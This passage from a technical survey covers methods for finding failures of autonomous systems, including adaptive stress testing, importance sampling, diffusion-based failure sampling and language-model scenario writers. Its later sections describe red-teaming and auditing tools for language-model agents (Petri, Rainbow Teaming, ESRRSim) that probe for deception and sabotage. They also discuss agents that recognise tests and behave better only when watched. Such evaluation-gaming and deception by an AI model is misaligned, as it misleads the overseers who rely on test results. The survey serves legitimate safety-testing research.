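1. Run a quality-diversity search on the surrogate's predictions alone, which fills a provisional archive.
2. Move any object that is in an impossible position to the nearest allowed one.
3. Run a selection of these scenarios in the simulator and add them to the real archive by their true scores and features.
4. Retrain the surrogate on the new results and start again with an empty provisional archive.

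If the surrogate wrongly predicts a failure, the search finds that scenario, the simulator shows the error, and the next surrogate learns from it. A failure wrongly rated as safe is harder to correct, but the search also looks for scenarios with different features, so it collects data from more of the scenario space.

After 10,000 simulator runs, this method had a higher QD-score than MAP-Elites on two of three tasks and showed no significant difference on the third. With the joystick-controlled arm, it found failures in which the user was almost perfect and the two objects were far apart, a region where MAP-Elites had found none. It saved computing time only on the shared-workspace tasks, where a run takes a couple of minutes. With the joystick arm, where a run takes seconds, training the surrogate took more time than it saved. The search also found failures caused by small errors in the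 simulator's model of the arm, which had put some objects out of reach. The team fixed these errors.

### Better ways to propose scenarios

Plain MAP-Elites proposes new scenarios by making small random changes, which can be slow when there are many parameters. Several improved versions use CMA-ES in the emitter, the part of the algorithm that proposes scenarios. CMA-ES learns which combinations of changes have worked and makes more of them. CMA-ME rewards one of its emitters for improving the archive, either by filling an empty cell or by replacing a stored scenario with a better one. If the criticality score is flat, though, that reward disappears once the nearby cells are full, and the emitter moves on. A later version, CMA-MAE, gradually raises the score a scenario needs to enter a cell, so the emitter can search the same area for longer.

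Cully (2021), in *Multi-Emitter MAP-Elites*, combined four emitters. One makes MAP-Elites' random changes, one improves the archive, one moves in a random direction through the feature space, and one looks only for the highest score. A bandit algorithm chooses the emitter e with the highest value of

R(e) + ζ √( ln t / N(e) ),

where R(e) is the share of its recent proposals that entered the archive, N(e) is how often the algorithm has chosen it, t is the total number of choices, and ζ sets how much to favour emitters with little data. With ζ = 0.1, an emitter with a 5% success rate after 4 choices scores 0.16, and one with a 10% success rate after 100 choices scores 0.12. The algorithm therefore gives the less familiar emitter another chance. On six optimisation and robot-control tasks, the combination filled archives faster and with better solutions than MAP-Elites or CMA-ME, or at least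 matched the better of them. Cully was searching for good solutions and controllers, so these results may not carry over to searches for failures.

The experiments of Bhatt and colleagues did involve failures, and no emitter was best on every task. On one shared-workspace task, their surrogate method significantly outperformed CMA-MAE but not plain MAP-Elites, probably because small random shifts of the objects were enough to vary the length of the robot's path. They also tried an emitter that follows the surrogate's gradients. It did better than CMA-MAE's emitter on the joystick-arm task, which has nine parameters, but worse on one of the two shared-workspace tasks, which have six.

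## Sampling failures according to how likely they are

An archive gives one cell each to a failure that might happen every week and a failure that might never happen while the agent is in use. A tester with a model of ordinary conditions can instead draw failures at random in proportion to their probability. The tester then doesn't have to choose features, a grid or a distance measure. If the agent has several likely ways to fail, a large enough sample will contain all of them.

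### The failure distribution

Let x again be a series of disturbances, such as gusts or an intruder's turns, and let p(x) be its probability under ordinary conditions. The failure distribution is

f(x) = p(x) · 1{x causes a failure} / P,

where P is the overall probability of failure. The formula removes every series that the agent survives and multiplies the rest by the same factor, so they keep their relative odds.

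Suppose the drone has two failure regions. In region A, the intruder comes head-on and the drone turns too late, which happens in 0.0001 of encounters. In region B, the intruder comes from behind and the two collide, which happens in 0.00005 of encounters. Two thirds of the draws from f come from A and one third from B, so ten draws have a 98% chance of including both. If B were 1,000 times rarer than A, the tester would need about 3,000 draws for a 95% chance of seeing it.

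The model p comes from data or from experts' judgement. The best-founded example is in aviation. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) drew realistic starting positions and pilot commands from a statistical model fitted to a large body of radar data from the whole national airspace. For encounters between three aircraft, however, they placed the aircraft on a circle, pointed them at its centre, and drew the speeds and heights uniformly from fixed ranges.

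### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the peak of the failure distribution, which is the single likeliest failure. It treats the environment as an adversary that chooses a disturbance xₜ at every time step, given the state sₜ of the simulation. Reinforcement learning trains the adversary to maximise

Πₜ p(xₜ | sₜ), provided that the run ends in a failure.

The adversary's reward has three parts:

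- a fixed bonus if the run ends in a failure
- −d if the run ends without one, where d is the distance at closest approach
- log p(xₜ | sₜ) at every earlier step.

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. Two disturbances with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.01 contribute −2.3 and −4.6, and their total of −6.9 is the logarithm of 0.001. The most likely failing run therefore has the highest total.

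Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, the family of systems that includes ACAS Xu. They had only a compiled program with a hidden internal state, so their search chose the random seed for each time step and returned to an earlier moment by replaying the seeds that led there. The algorithm, Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree of these seeds. It uses most of its runs on branches that have scored well, with a bonus for branches it has rarely tried.

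The search found a near mid-air collision in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 between three. Random sampling with the same computing time found none in the two-aircraft encounters. In several failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a simulated pilot took to respond, so the one told to climb started from below the other. In some three-aircraft failures, all three received conflicting coordination messages and the same target climb rate, so they drew closer without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of this defect and were working on it.

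Researchers soon applied the method to autonomous driving. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning finds failures more efficiently than tree search, and that the failures it finds are more likely to occur.

### Why the search returns one kind of failure

The objective has one best answer and gives no extra reward for finding a second kind of failure, so a search that works well keeps returning to that answer. Lee and colleagues note that once the adversary has found a failure, it puts all its remaining effort into making the disturbances more likely.

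In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) simulated a pedestrian crossing where an adversary controlled the pedestrians' movements and the errors in the car's sensors. With two cars and two pedestrians, most of the failures were of one kind: the leading car stopped well before the crossing, and a pedestrian then walked up to the car. Engineers can learn little from these failures because the car did nothing wrong.

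They tried two changes to the reward. The first counts a collision only if the car broke a set of formal driving rules for more than a chosen share of the run. In a simpler test with one car and one pedestrian, the original reward mostly produced collisions in which the car was not at fault. With the new reward, the car behaved improperly in every recorded collision, and in most it did so for over a quarter of the run. In one collision, sensor errors kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian in front of it.

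The second change gives each failure a bonus based on its average distance from the best failures so far. This made the set of failures more varied. But the most likely failure no longer gets the highest reward, so the tester has to decide how much likelihood to give up for more variety.

In *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems*, Beard and Baheri (2022) also argue that testers trained by reinforcement learning exploit known failures too much. Once the adversary has settled on one path, their algorithm finds the step where the top-ranked action is furthest ahead of the second and lowers the reward there. They tested it on a 4-by-4 grid, far smaller than any of the standard testbeds.

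### Correcting for a biased sample

Importance sampling makes it possible to estimate the failure probability from a search that favours failures. The tester draws N series from a proposal distribution q, under which failures are common, and calculates

P̂ = (1/N) · Σᵢ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] · 1{xᵢ causes a failure}.

Weighting each failure by the ratio p/q corrects the bias. Suppose 400 of 1,000 runs fail, and each failing series is 4,000 times as likely under q as under p. Each failure then counts as 0.00025, and the estimated failure probability is 400 × 0.00025 / 1,000 = 0.0001, or 0.01%, compared with a raw failure rate of 40%.

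The best possible proposal is the failure distribution itself. Every draw from it fails and every weight equals P, the failure probability that the tester wants to find, so a single run would give the exact answer. In practice, testers can't calculate this proposal because its formula contains P.

The cross-entropy method approaches it in steps. The tester chooses a family of distributions with adjustable parameters, such as normal distributions, and then:

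1. Starts with a q close to p.
2. Draws a batch of disturbance series from q, runs them and scores how close each came to failure.
3. Sets a threshold so that a fixed share of the batch, usually between 1% and 20%, scores as more critical. Once that threshold would lie beyond the failure limit, the failure limit replaces it.
4. Fits a new q to the series past the threshold, counting each with its weight p/q.
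5. Repeats steps 2 to 4 until the threshold has reached the failure limit, then uses the final q for the estimate.

For example, let gust strength follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the drone crash at a strength of 4 or more. The proposals are normal distributions with the same standard deviation and an adjustable mean, and each round keeps the strongest 10% of gusts. With large batches, the rounds go like this:

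| Round | Mean of q | Share of draws that crash | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.003% | 1.28 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 1.2% | 3.04 |
| 3 | 3.32 | 25% | 4 |
| Final proposal | 4.23 | 59% | |

A failure that random testing would find about once in 32,000 runs now occurs in more than half of runs. The method works less well when the chosen family fits the failures badly. For a left turn at a T-junction, Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer found that it increased the share of runs ending in a collision only from 0.8% to 0.9%, and with five vehicles only from 0.11% to 0.27%.

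### The region that the sampler never visits

The formula for P̂ is correct only if q can produce every series that leads to a failure. Take the drone's two failure regions, whose true total probability is 0.00015. Suppose the proposal puts half its draws in region A, all with a weight of 0.0002, and none in region B. In 10,000 runs it finds about 5,000 failures, and the estimate is

5,000 × 0.0002 / 10,000 = 0.0001,

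which is a third too low. The estimated standard error is 0.000001, so the tester would report a 95% interval of 0.000098 to 0.000102. The true value lies 50 standard errors away. More runs only narrow the interval around the wrong number.

The usual warning signs do not appear either. According to the survey by Corso and colleagues, very large weights or few effective samples indicate a poor proposal. Here all the failures have the same small weight, so the proposal looks excellent.

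One safeguard is to draw some scenarios from p itself. If a fifth of the draws come from p, the sampler reaches region B once in 100,000 draws, and the formula is correct on average. But a campaign of 10,000 runs still misses B 90% of the time and gives an estimate of about 0.0001. If it hits B once, that failure has a weight of 5 and raises the estimate to about 0.0006, four times the true value. The tester can at least tell from the large weight that something is wrong.

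Arief, Cen and colleagues (2022), in *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties*, warn that rare failures lead to dangerous underestimates that are extremely hard to detect. A tester who has already found B through another search can avoid such an underestimate by building a proposal that includes B.

### Covering several regions

**Multilevel splitting** represents the failure distribution with a set of scenarios instead of a formula. The tester draws scenarios from p, keeps the most critical tenth, and copies those until the set is back to its original size. The least critical scenario kept sets the threshold. The tester then makes a series of small random changes to each copy, accepting them at rates that keep the scenarios distributed according to p but rejecting any change that would make a scenario less critical than the threshold. This is a form of Markov chain sampling, like the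 Metropolis algorithm. The tester repeats these steps until the threshold reaches the failure limit. If that takes four rounds, the estimated failure probability is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000.

A crowd of scenarios can occupy several regions at once, but the early rounds may empty one of them. If scenarios on the way to B look safer than those on the way to A, they may all be discarded, and the random walks are too short to reach B's region again. *A Bayesian approach to breaking things* (2023) uses gradients to speed up this general kind of sampling, so it needs a differentiable simulator.

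**Mixture proposals** use one bell-shaped distribution for each failure region. Arief and colleagues train a neural network to separate failures from safe runs, then find the most likely point that the network classes as a failure. They rule out everything beyond a flat boundary through that point and repeat the search until no failures remain. The proposal centers one distribution at each point found. For a relative error of 10%, it needed 43 times fewer samples than random testing, and over 600 times fewer when the system under test was a traffic-sign classifier. At a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, random testing takes about a million runs to reach a standard error of 10% of the estimate, so 43 times fewer would be about 23,000. A failure region missing from the network's training data gets no distribution.

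**Dynamic programming** builds the failure distribution one step at a time. Let v(s) be the probability of an eventual failure from state s. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer proved that choosing each disturbance with probability

p(x | s) · v(s′) / v(s),

where s′ is the next state, produces exactly the failure distribution if v is correct. Suppose the intruder holds its course 99% of the time, after which the chance of a collision is 0.001, and turns 1% of the time, after which it is 0.2. Then v(s) = 0.00099 + 0.002 = 0.00299, and the sampler makes the intruder turn in 67% of runs.

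On the T-junction, 16.7% of runs then ended in a collision, rising to 22.2% with five vehicles. The average log-likelihoods were −0.66 and −0.95 respectively, much closer to ordinary driving than with equal probabilities. Because the number of states grows from 900 for one vehicle to 810,000 for two and about 6 × 10¹⁴ for five, the team solved each pair of vehicles separately and trained a network to combine the answers.

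### Diffusion-based failure sampling

G-Model generates scenarios with a diffusion model, a kind of network that can represent far more complicated probability distributions than a few bell curves can. During training, a program adds noise to examples in small steps until only noise remains, and the network learns to undo each step. To generate a new example, the network starts from pure noise and undoes every step.

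Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, train such a network to write a series of disturbances for a requested robustness, the margin by which a run avoids failure. The method, DiFS, works like this:

1. Draw 10,000 series from p, run them and record the robustness of each.
2. Set a threshold that the worst half of the runs fall below (or the worst 30% on the hardest problem), and train the network on the recorded runs.
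3. Request robustness levels spread evenly between the threshold and failure, generate 10,000 new series and run them.
4. Add the results to the data, lower the threshold, and retrain on the runs that came close enough to failure.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the threshold reaches the failure limit.

On a toy problem, the loop took four rounds with robustness-level requests and eight without them. However, it has no p/q weights to correct the balance between regions, so an error in one round's model carries over into the next round's data.

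The five test problems ranged from two dimensions to 1,200:

| Problem | What varies | Dimensions | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy | two random numbers | 2 | 1 in 270,000 |
| Pendulum | pushes on the pendulum | 100 | 1 in 4,800 |
| Road junction | sensor errors | 96 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Lunar Lander | sensor errors | 400 | 1 in 1.8 million |
| F-16 autopilot | sensor errors | 1,200 | 1 in 9,100 |

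The figure for the toy problem is calculated from the normal distribution, and the others are estimates from long random campaigns. The campaign for Lunar Lander took two billion runs, or 520 days on one processor core, and gave the team a sample of true failures for comparison. Coverage is the share of these failures with at least one generated series nearby. The rival methods were adaptive stress testing and the cross-entropy method with two bell curves. All methods used the same number of simulations.

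| Method | Lander: draws that fail | Coverage | F-16: draws that fail | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiFS | 67% | 88% | 69% | 98% |
| Cross-entropy, two bells | 0% | none | 42% | 34% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 91% | 3% | 41% | 0.2% |

On Lunar Lander, adaptive stress testing produced the most failures per run but covered almost none of the failure distribution. DiFS needed 100,000 runs, while random testing takes an average of 1.8 million to find one failure.

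These problems only mildly test whether a method can find several failure regions. Delecki and colleagues found more than one kind of disturbance only on the pendulum and the lander, and in each case the two kinds were mirror images, such as falling left and falling right. The toy problem's two regions are also mirror images and are equally likely. None of the problems is known to have a second region much rarer than the first, which is the situation that misleads a tester.

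That situation arose when *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) applied the same approach to a car at a four-way intersection. Failures were much more frequent in the scenario labelled North, and failures from that scenario soon dominated the training data, so the researchers trained a separate model for each scenario. This restores variety, but the tester has to know the scenarios in advance, much as the user of an archive has to choose features.

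### Counts, rates and unreliable models

The ACAS X results show how much the share of encounters in which a search finds a failure can differ from the probability of failure. Adaptive stress testing found a near mid-air collision in 18% of its two-aircraft encounters, meaning that for 18% of the starting positions, the search found at least one path to such a collision. In about six million simulated encounters, a later version of the system had a near mid-air collision with a probability of 0.00017, roughly a thousand times lower.

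Failure counts can rank two systems correctly. Lee and colleagues also searched 2,700 encounters for collisions that occur with ACAS X but not with its predecessor, TCAS, and found 28. The reverse search found 39 collisions that occur with TCAS but not with ACAS X. In large random simulations, collision risk was also 17% to 54% lower with ACAS X than with TCAS. But the ratio of 28 to 39 does not measure that reduction, because it depends on how the search selected its runs.

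Variety has the same limitation. Suppose a tester finds 50 kinds of failure, one with a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the other 49 with a probability of 1 in a trillion each. Repairing the 49 would eliminate almost every kind of failure found but leave the risk practically unchanged. A sampler that follows the failure distribution would return the one common kind nearly every time, which is more useful than a varied list to a tester who wants to reduce accidents. After that failure is repaired, a new campaign will show which one is now most likely.

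The main objection to ranking failures this way is that models of ordinary conditions are least reliable for rare events, where there is little data. If the true standard deviation of the gusts is 10% larger than the model assumes, gusts above one assumed standard deviation are only 14% more common than predicted, but gusts above five are almost ten times as common as predicted.

A model can overestimate or underestimate how likely a failure is. Some of the collisions that Lee and colleagues found involved a pilot who suddenly climbed or dived towards a passing aircraft. They judged such manoeuvres even rarer than their model predicted, partly because the simulator left out the early traffic alerts that pilots receive. In the Lunar Lander experiment, the likely failures came from nearly constant errors in the craft's observed position and angle. If the errors at each of the 200 steps are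 independent, an average error of 0.2 is about five standard deviations from its expected value, but a badly mounted sensor would produce that error on every landing.

A likelihood model can reasonably separate a failure expected once in 10,000 encounters from one expected once in a trillion, but it gives little reason to prefer a one-in-a-billion failure to a one-in-ten-billion failure. A tester can also check how much the result depends on the likelihood model p without rerunning the simulator. The weights p/q apply to existing runs, so replacing p with a version with more extreme gusts, or with sensor errors that persist, gives a new estimate from the same failures. If a few runs then carry most of the weight, the old proposal q rarely sampled the scenarios that now matter, and the tester needs new runs of those scenarios.

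## Generative and language models as scenario writers

Sampling failures by likelihood requires a probability model of ordinary conditions, and mutating scenarios requires a list of parameters to change. A model trained on large amounts of data can supply some of this. For example, a language model can suggest a child running out from behind a parked bus, even though the parameters of the standard CARLA testbed describe only vehicles. Its suggestions also roughly reflect what is plausible, unlike uniform random draws.

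But such a model also tends to repeat itself. If its training makes it associate danger with parked buses, it may write the same scene fifty times with different street names. This is the repetition trap again, but clearing out the seed pool doesn't help because the repetition comes from the model.

### A diffusion model that writes whole scenarios

*Generative model-based testing on decision-making policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents G-Model, an early tool of this kind, built around a diffusion model. To encourage variety, G-Model favours scenarios whose runs end in unfamiliar states, much as novelty search favours robots that stop in unvisited places.

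The generator starts each scenario from fresh noise rather than from a stored scenario, so it explores globally. If it keeps returning to one area, that is because of what it has learned.

*Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* compares G-Model with CureFuzz and MDPFuzz in twelve-hour campaigns. The coverage figures below are the share of cells each tool reached in a grid with five intervals per parameter, except on BipedalWalker, where they count types of ground. The figure of 138 crashes on ACAS Xu is calculated from a reported percentage.

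| Agent | Crashes: MDPFuzz | Crashes: G-Model | Coverage: MDPFuzz | Coverage: G-Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, reinforcement learning | 120 | 158 | 7.3% | 5.0% |
| ACAS Xu | 183 | 138 | 5.3% | 6.7% |
| CARLA, imitation learning | 86 | 113 | 6.4% | 6.7% |
| Coop Navi | 52 | 185 | 0.034% | 0.021% |
| BipedalWalker | 126 | 281 | 0.065% | 0.011% |

G-Model found more crashes than MDPFuzz on four of the five agents but covered less of the space on three of those four. On Coop Navi, it found more than twice as many crashes as CureFuzz (85). The CureFuzz developers plotted the crashes and found that G-Model's bunched near the edge of the area where agents may start, which explains the low coverage. This pattern would appear if the generator produced numbers outside the valid range and a program moved them back to the limit, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

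This comparison should be interpreted cautiously because the developers of a competing tool ran it, and G-Model's largest gains over MDPFuzz came on the two agents where the public MDPFuzz code had faults. In Kang and colleagues' comparison, G-Model's CARLA crashes varied in their trajectories but hardly in their starting scenarios, as expected given that its guidance rewards different endings and ignores how a run began.

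### A language model in the loop

*Exploring Critical Testing Scenarios for Decision-Making Policies* (2024) replaces the diffusion model with a general-purpose language model. The prompt describes the task and the scenario format. The language model writes a scenario, the simulator runs the agent in it, and the result goes into the next prompt.

Language models are poor at fine adjustments, and this one tended to write round numbers. Suppose the drone fails only when the intruder starts between 1,130 and 1,170 feet away, and the model always writes distances in hundreds of feet. It will skip from 1,100 to 1,200 and never find the failure, however accurately it represents the encounter. Adding a random change with a standard deviation of 50 feet to 1,100 gives a distance in the failing range 19% of the time.

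The tool therefore uses the language model to rewrite stored scenarios that show little potential (global exploration) and makes small random changes to those already close to failure (local perturbation). DiCriTest switches when the recent failure rate drops, whereas this tool chooses the method for each scenario separately, so one campaign can explore and refine at the same time.

The paper reports that its method found more failures, and more varied ones, than MDPFuzz on five agents. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because in the replication MDPFuzz usually did at least as well without its novelty score. A language model's advantage should also depend on the task, since its training data includes plenty of text about road accidents but probably very little about which sequence of stumps and pits will trip a particular two-legged robot.

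### ScenGE: a threat first, then the traffic

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe ScenGE, a tool for testing self-driving cars that also works at two scales:

1. The tester describes an ordinary scene, such as a car turning at a junction.
2. A program looks up relevant entries in a collection of 27 driving regulations, 100 questions from driving-licence tests and 14 typical pre-crash situations.
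3. A language model uses these to invent one threat, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked truck, and fills in a template that the simulator can run.
4. The simulator adds ten background vehicles and records their paths.
5. The tool picks the four vehicles whose paths matter most to the tested car and the threat, and bends about 60% of each path by small gradient steps. For each vehicle, this stretch is centred on the moment when its path matters most.
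6. The simulator replays the scene, with the four vehicles following their new paths.

Steps 2 and 3 are the global part. Step 5 is the local part, and it minimises a weighted sum for each chosen vehicle:

The weighted sum is 0.3 × (distance to the tested car) + 0.2 × (distance from the line of sight between the tested car and the threat) + 0.5 × (abruptness of its movement).

A low first term takes away room to swerve, a low second term hides the pedestrian, and a low third term keeps the driving smooth. (The published formula maximises this sum, which would drive the vehicles away. The accompanying text makes clear that the distances should be small.)

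Liu and colleagues tested three driving agents trained by reinforcement learning, with 800 scenarios from each tool. ScenGE's scenarios ended in a collision 82.0% of the time. The next best tool, ChatScene, which also uses a language model, reached 75.1%, and four older tools reached 40% to 49%. The headline gain of 31.96% is the percentage-point difference between ScenGE and the average of the five other tools. The gain over ChatScene alone is 6.9 points, and ChatScene did slightly better in two of the eight kinds of traffic situation.

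Experiments that removed one part at a time suggest that no single part matters much. The collision rate fell to 77.4% without the licence questions, 79.4% without the regulations and 80.5% without the pre-crash situations. Using a different language model gave a rate of 81.3%. Adjusting six background vehicles instead of four lowered the rate to 78.1%, perhaps because the obvious chaos made the agents drive cautiously.

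Another test, on LMDrive, a driving agent that uses a language model, added the two stages one at a time. LMDrive's average driving score fell from 87.7 in ordinary scenes to 83.7 with the threat alone and 80.4 with both the threat and the adjusted traffic. The last two scores each had a reported spread of about five points, so the traffic's contribution is uncertain.

Some evidence suggests that the scenarios are realistic. Thirty licensed drivers watched videos of 40 scenarios and rated their plausibility at 4.8 out of 5 on average. The team also recreated two of the scenes with a real car on a closed road and ran each 15 times. The car reacted too late to a pedestrian in 11 runs and failed to avoid a scooter in nine. However, the background vehicles in the simulator follow a script and do not react to the tested car, so real drivers might have prevented some of the simulated collisions.

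ScenGE's experiments provide little evidence about variety, because Liu and colleagues report no diversity score. They describe generating scenarios in batches, for example five scripts with 20 variations each. If the main experiment used batches of that size, its 800 scenarios came from only 40 invented threats. The tool also doesn't use the outcome of one run when inventing the next threat, so it cannot detect when 20 variations have all exposed the same weakness.

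### When the agent is itself a language model

Some language models act as agents in a simulator. In *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations*, Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues asked language models to drive on a simulated motorway by choosing between five actions, such as braking or changing lanes. They froze a drive at one moment and searched for ways of presenting it that would disrupt the model's decision. The search could remove a sensor, add noise, shuffle the order of the details, leave out worked examples, or ask for cautious or aggressive driving.

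These changes combine into 240 different prompts. Trying each prompt at 20 moments, with five answers each time, takes 24,000 calls to the model, which could cost more than $100. The team therefore used adaptive stress testing, with the same kind of tree search that found aircraft collisions. One of their scores uses the normalised entropy that Bartlett and colleagues apply to clusters of failures to measure how much the five answers disagree. The score is 0 if all five answers are "brake" and 0.42 if three are "brake" and two are "accelerate". The search receives a reward for each change that raises the score.

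Tree search handles local exploration. For global exploration, the team chose the 20 moments whose descriptions were least similar to all the others. They measured similarity with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

Disagreement can signal a failure but doesn't prove one, since braking and staying in lane may both be safe. A single bad decision may also do no harm, as Pang and colleagues showed by forcing steering errors. Chakraborty and colleagues also tried a score based on the simulator's reward, which is closer to what a tester wants but requires a reward function the tester may not have.

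Other language-model agents answer email, edit code or manage files. A test scenario for them consists of written instructions, a set of tools, the tools' replies and a simulated user. It has no fixed list of bounded parameters, so the tester cannot sample scenarios uniformly or on a grid. The tester wants to know whether the agent lied to the user or sabotaged its task. These failures usually don't cause a crash, and another language model usually judges whether they occurred.

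Petri, which the AI company Anthropic released in 2025, automates such tests. A language model called the auditor invents the situation, plays the user, fakes the tools' replies and adapts to what the agent does. Another model, the judge, scores the transcript. *AuditBench* (2026), which compares ways of finding hidden behaviours in language models, ran the auditor three times on each of 106 short descriptions of starting situations, with up to 15 turns per conversation. This produced about 318 transcripts for each agent, and the 50 with the highest scores for strange and worrying behaviour were selected for closer study.

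The 106 descriptions provide global exploration, and the auditor's turn-by-turn adjustments are a form of local search. The ranking doesn't reward variety, however, so with three transcripts from each description, the top 50 could come from as few as 17 of the 106 situations. Bloom, a companion tool from 2025, searches more locally. According to *ANCHOR* (2026), Bloom examines one kind of bad behaviour in depth, whereas Petri tests many hypotheses that a researcher specifies.

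An auditor can also miss failures because of its own behavior, a problem that a fuzzer adding noise to starting positions doesn't have. ANCHOR tests whether agents will help users who want to cause catastrophic harm, so its auditor has to play such a user. The paper reports that existing auditors either refuse this role or fail to get the agent to do harmful work, which makes the agent look safer than it is.

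*Audit tools of the trade* (2026) gave Petri's auditor extra material. A real codebase sometimes reduced how much bad behaviour the auditor brought out, and transcripts of the agent's earlier behaviour gave no convincing benefit. This is another reason for caution about a single campaign, since a low failure count may reflect the material the auditor was given.

### Keeping text scenarios apart

Rainbow Teaming (Samvelyan et al., 2024) enforces variety by applying MAP-Elites to prompts that make a chatbot misbehave. Its grid has types of risk, such as fraud, on one axis and styles, such as role play, on the other. A language model rewrites a stored prompt to fit a chosen cell, and the chatbot answers both the new prompt and the one already in that cell. A judge compares the answers, and the cell keeps whichever prompt drew the more harmful one.

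With ten risks and ten styles, the archive holds at most 100 prompts, and a successful prompt in one cell cannot displace prompts in the others. A prompt's cell depends on what the rewriter was asked to produce, whereas in robot testing the cell usually depends on what happened in the run. Two cells may therefore hold prompts that work for the same reason. The grid also contains only the risks and styles that someone thought to list.

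Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI*, use a list of risks together with a memory. Their tool, ESRRSim, starts from seven types of risk, including deception and sabotage of research, which they divide into 20 subtypes. They pair these with kinds of situation, such as a game with hidden information or a long planning task, which gives 25 combinations. For each combination they wrote two or three examples by hand. The tool then works like this:

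1. A language model writes one new scenario for a combination, without seeing any scenario that the tool has already accepted.
2. A second model, the critic, checks that the scenario is realistic, fits the risk, requires real reasoning and contains a clear decision.
3. A program computes the draft's embedding u and compares it with the embedding v of every accepted scenario for the same combination, using the cosine similarity (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖). This is close to 1 for texts with nearly the same meaning.
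4. If any similarity exceeds a threshold, the critic sends the draft back with instructions, and may suggest a new setting such as customer support or financial trading.
5. A third model revises the draft, and the loop repeats up to a fixed limit.
6. The tool stores the accepted scenario and turns it into a finished prompt with its own marking scheme.

The first step hides earlier scenarios from the writer, whereas the 2024 loop puts earlier results into the next prompt. Kumarage and colleagues argue that a writer shown existing scenarios produces small variations on them. The choice between the two is the usual trade-off between depth and breadth, since feedback helps a search get closer to a failure but hiding the history helps it stay varied.

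ESRRSim aims only for breadth. Its revision loop makes small changes to a draft, as a local search would, but only to satisfy the critic. The agent under test is not involved until the scenarios are finished. ESRRSim produced more than 1,000 scenarios, about 40 for each combination.

The memory's main weakness is the embedding. Suppose that in one draft, an agent that schedules hospital staff finds that monitoring is switched off and can now hide a mistake. A second draft moves the same plot to a bank. Almost every noun is different, so the similarity might be only 0.6, and a threshold of 0.85 would accept the second draft as new. A search that rewards embedding distance can fill its archive with the same plot in different settings, just as irrelevant parameters make a repeated collision look new.

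Kumarage and colleagues anticipated this and added tags for plots that writers tend to reuse: monitoring is offline, a superior asks for something unethical, or nobody will ever know. Both drafts above would get the first tag. But the tags work only for plots on the list. The check also compares scenarios only within one combination, so the same plot can appear under both deception and sabotage.

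### Mistaken judges and agents that recognise a test

A collision is easy to detect, but judging transcripts for deception is error-prone. Suppose 10 of 1,000 runs contain real deception, and the judge catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless runs. It would flag nine real cases and about 50 false ones. Choosing the highest-scoring transcripts makes this worse because it favours those the judge overrates, just as maximising a surrogate's prediction favours scenarios where the surrogate is overconfident. If the judge consistently overlooks one kind of deception, that kind will be missing from the results however varied the scenarios are.

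Kumarage and colleagues try to reduce such errors with a separate checklist for each scenario. Each checklist has 10 to 15 points about the agent's answer and 8 to 12 about its written reasoning, all weighted by how strongly they indicate the risk. They argue that a general checklist would not distinguish bluffing in a game from deliberately failing an exam, and would miss signs specific to each. But a language model also writes these checklists, so a mistake in one affects every agent tested on that scenario.

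The agent may also notice that it is in a test and behave better than usual. ESRRSim's prompts never contain words such as "test" or "benchmark", but a contrived plot can still reveal the test. Across 11 language models, the share of scenarios with risky behaviour ranged from 14.45% to 72.72%, and newer generations did much better. Kumarage and colleagues suggest that newer models may increasingly recognise evaluations and adapt to them.

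The failure rate alone cannot show whether an agent has become safer or only better at recognising tests. Suppose an agent misbehaves in half of the scenarios it takes for real and in none that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 10% of the tests, the measured failure rate is 45%. If its successor recognises 70%, the rate is 15%, although both agents behave the same in real use. A guided search also treats each recognised test as a safe scenario, so it moves away from areas where the agent might in fact fail.

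Several newer tools therefore try to make the scenarios more realistic. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) points out that an auditor who builds a setting from nothing tends to produce inconsistencies and other clues. Petri 2.0, from 2026, improves the realism of the settings, and a tool called Gram tells its auditor to observe rather than provoke. Others start from recorded work:

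- LURE replays a real session of an agent at work and adds a single new request at the end.
- A sabotage test from AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, cuts off an artificial record of an agent sabotaging its task and asks the tested agent to continue.
- Anthropic began some audits of its Mythos 5 model from selected internal coding sessions.
- Continuation audits start from public coding sessions in which nothing had gone wrong.

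Adding one request to a real session makes a small change to a scenario that certainly could occur, so the breadth of the search depends on which sessions were collected. If they all come from programmers, the search will not reveal how the agent handles a hospital's records. Some of the gain in realism therefore reduces variety.

### Grouping failures by cause

Embeddings and grids both measure how different failures look, but an engineer wants to know whether they have different causes. Chu, He and colleagues (2026), in *NeSy-CSA*, present a tool that traces each failure to a cause. It combines a language model with ordinary program code:

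1. The language model suggests factors that might explain failures, such as the distance between two agents, and writes a short program to calculate each one from a run.
2. The tool removes factors that duplicate others in both description and calculation.
3. It compares the remaining factors in failed and successful runs, and keeps those that differ significantly and by more than half a standard deviation.
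4. The language model breaks the analysis into a series of smaller questions, once for each testbed, and a program checks that every question uses only earlier answers.
5. For each failure, program code answers the questions that can be calculated, and the language model answers the rest from that evidence.

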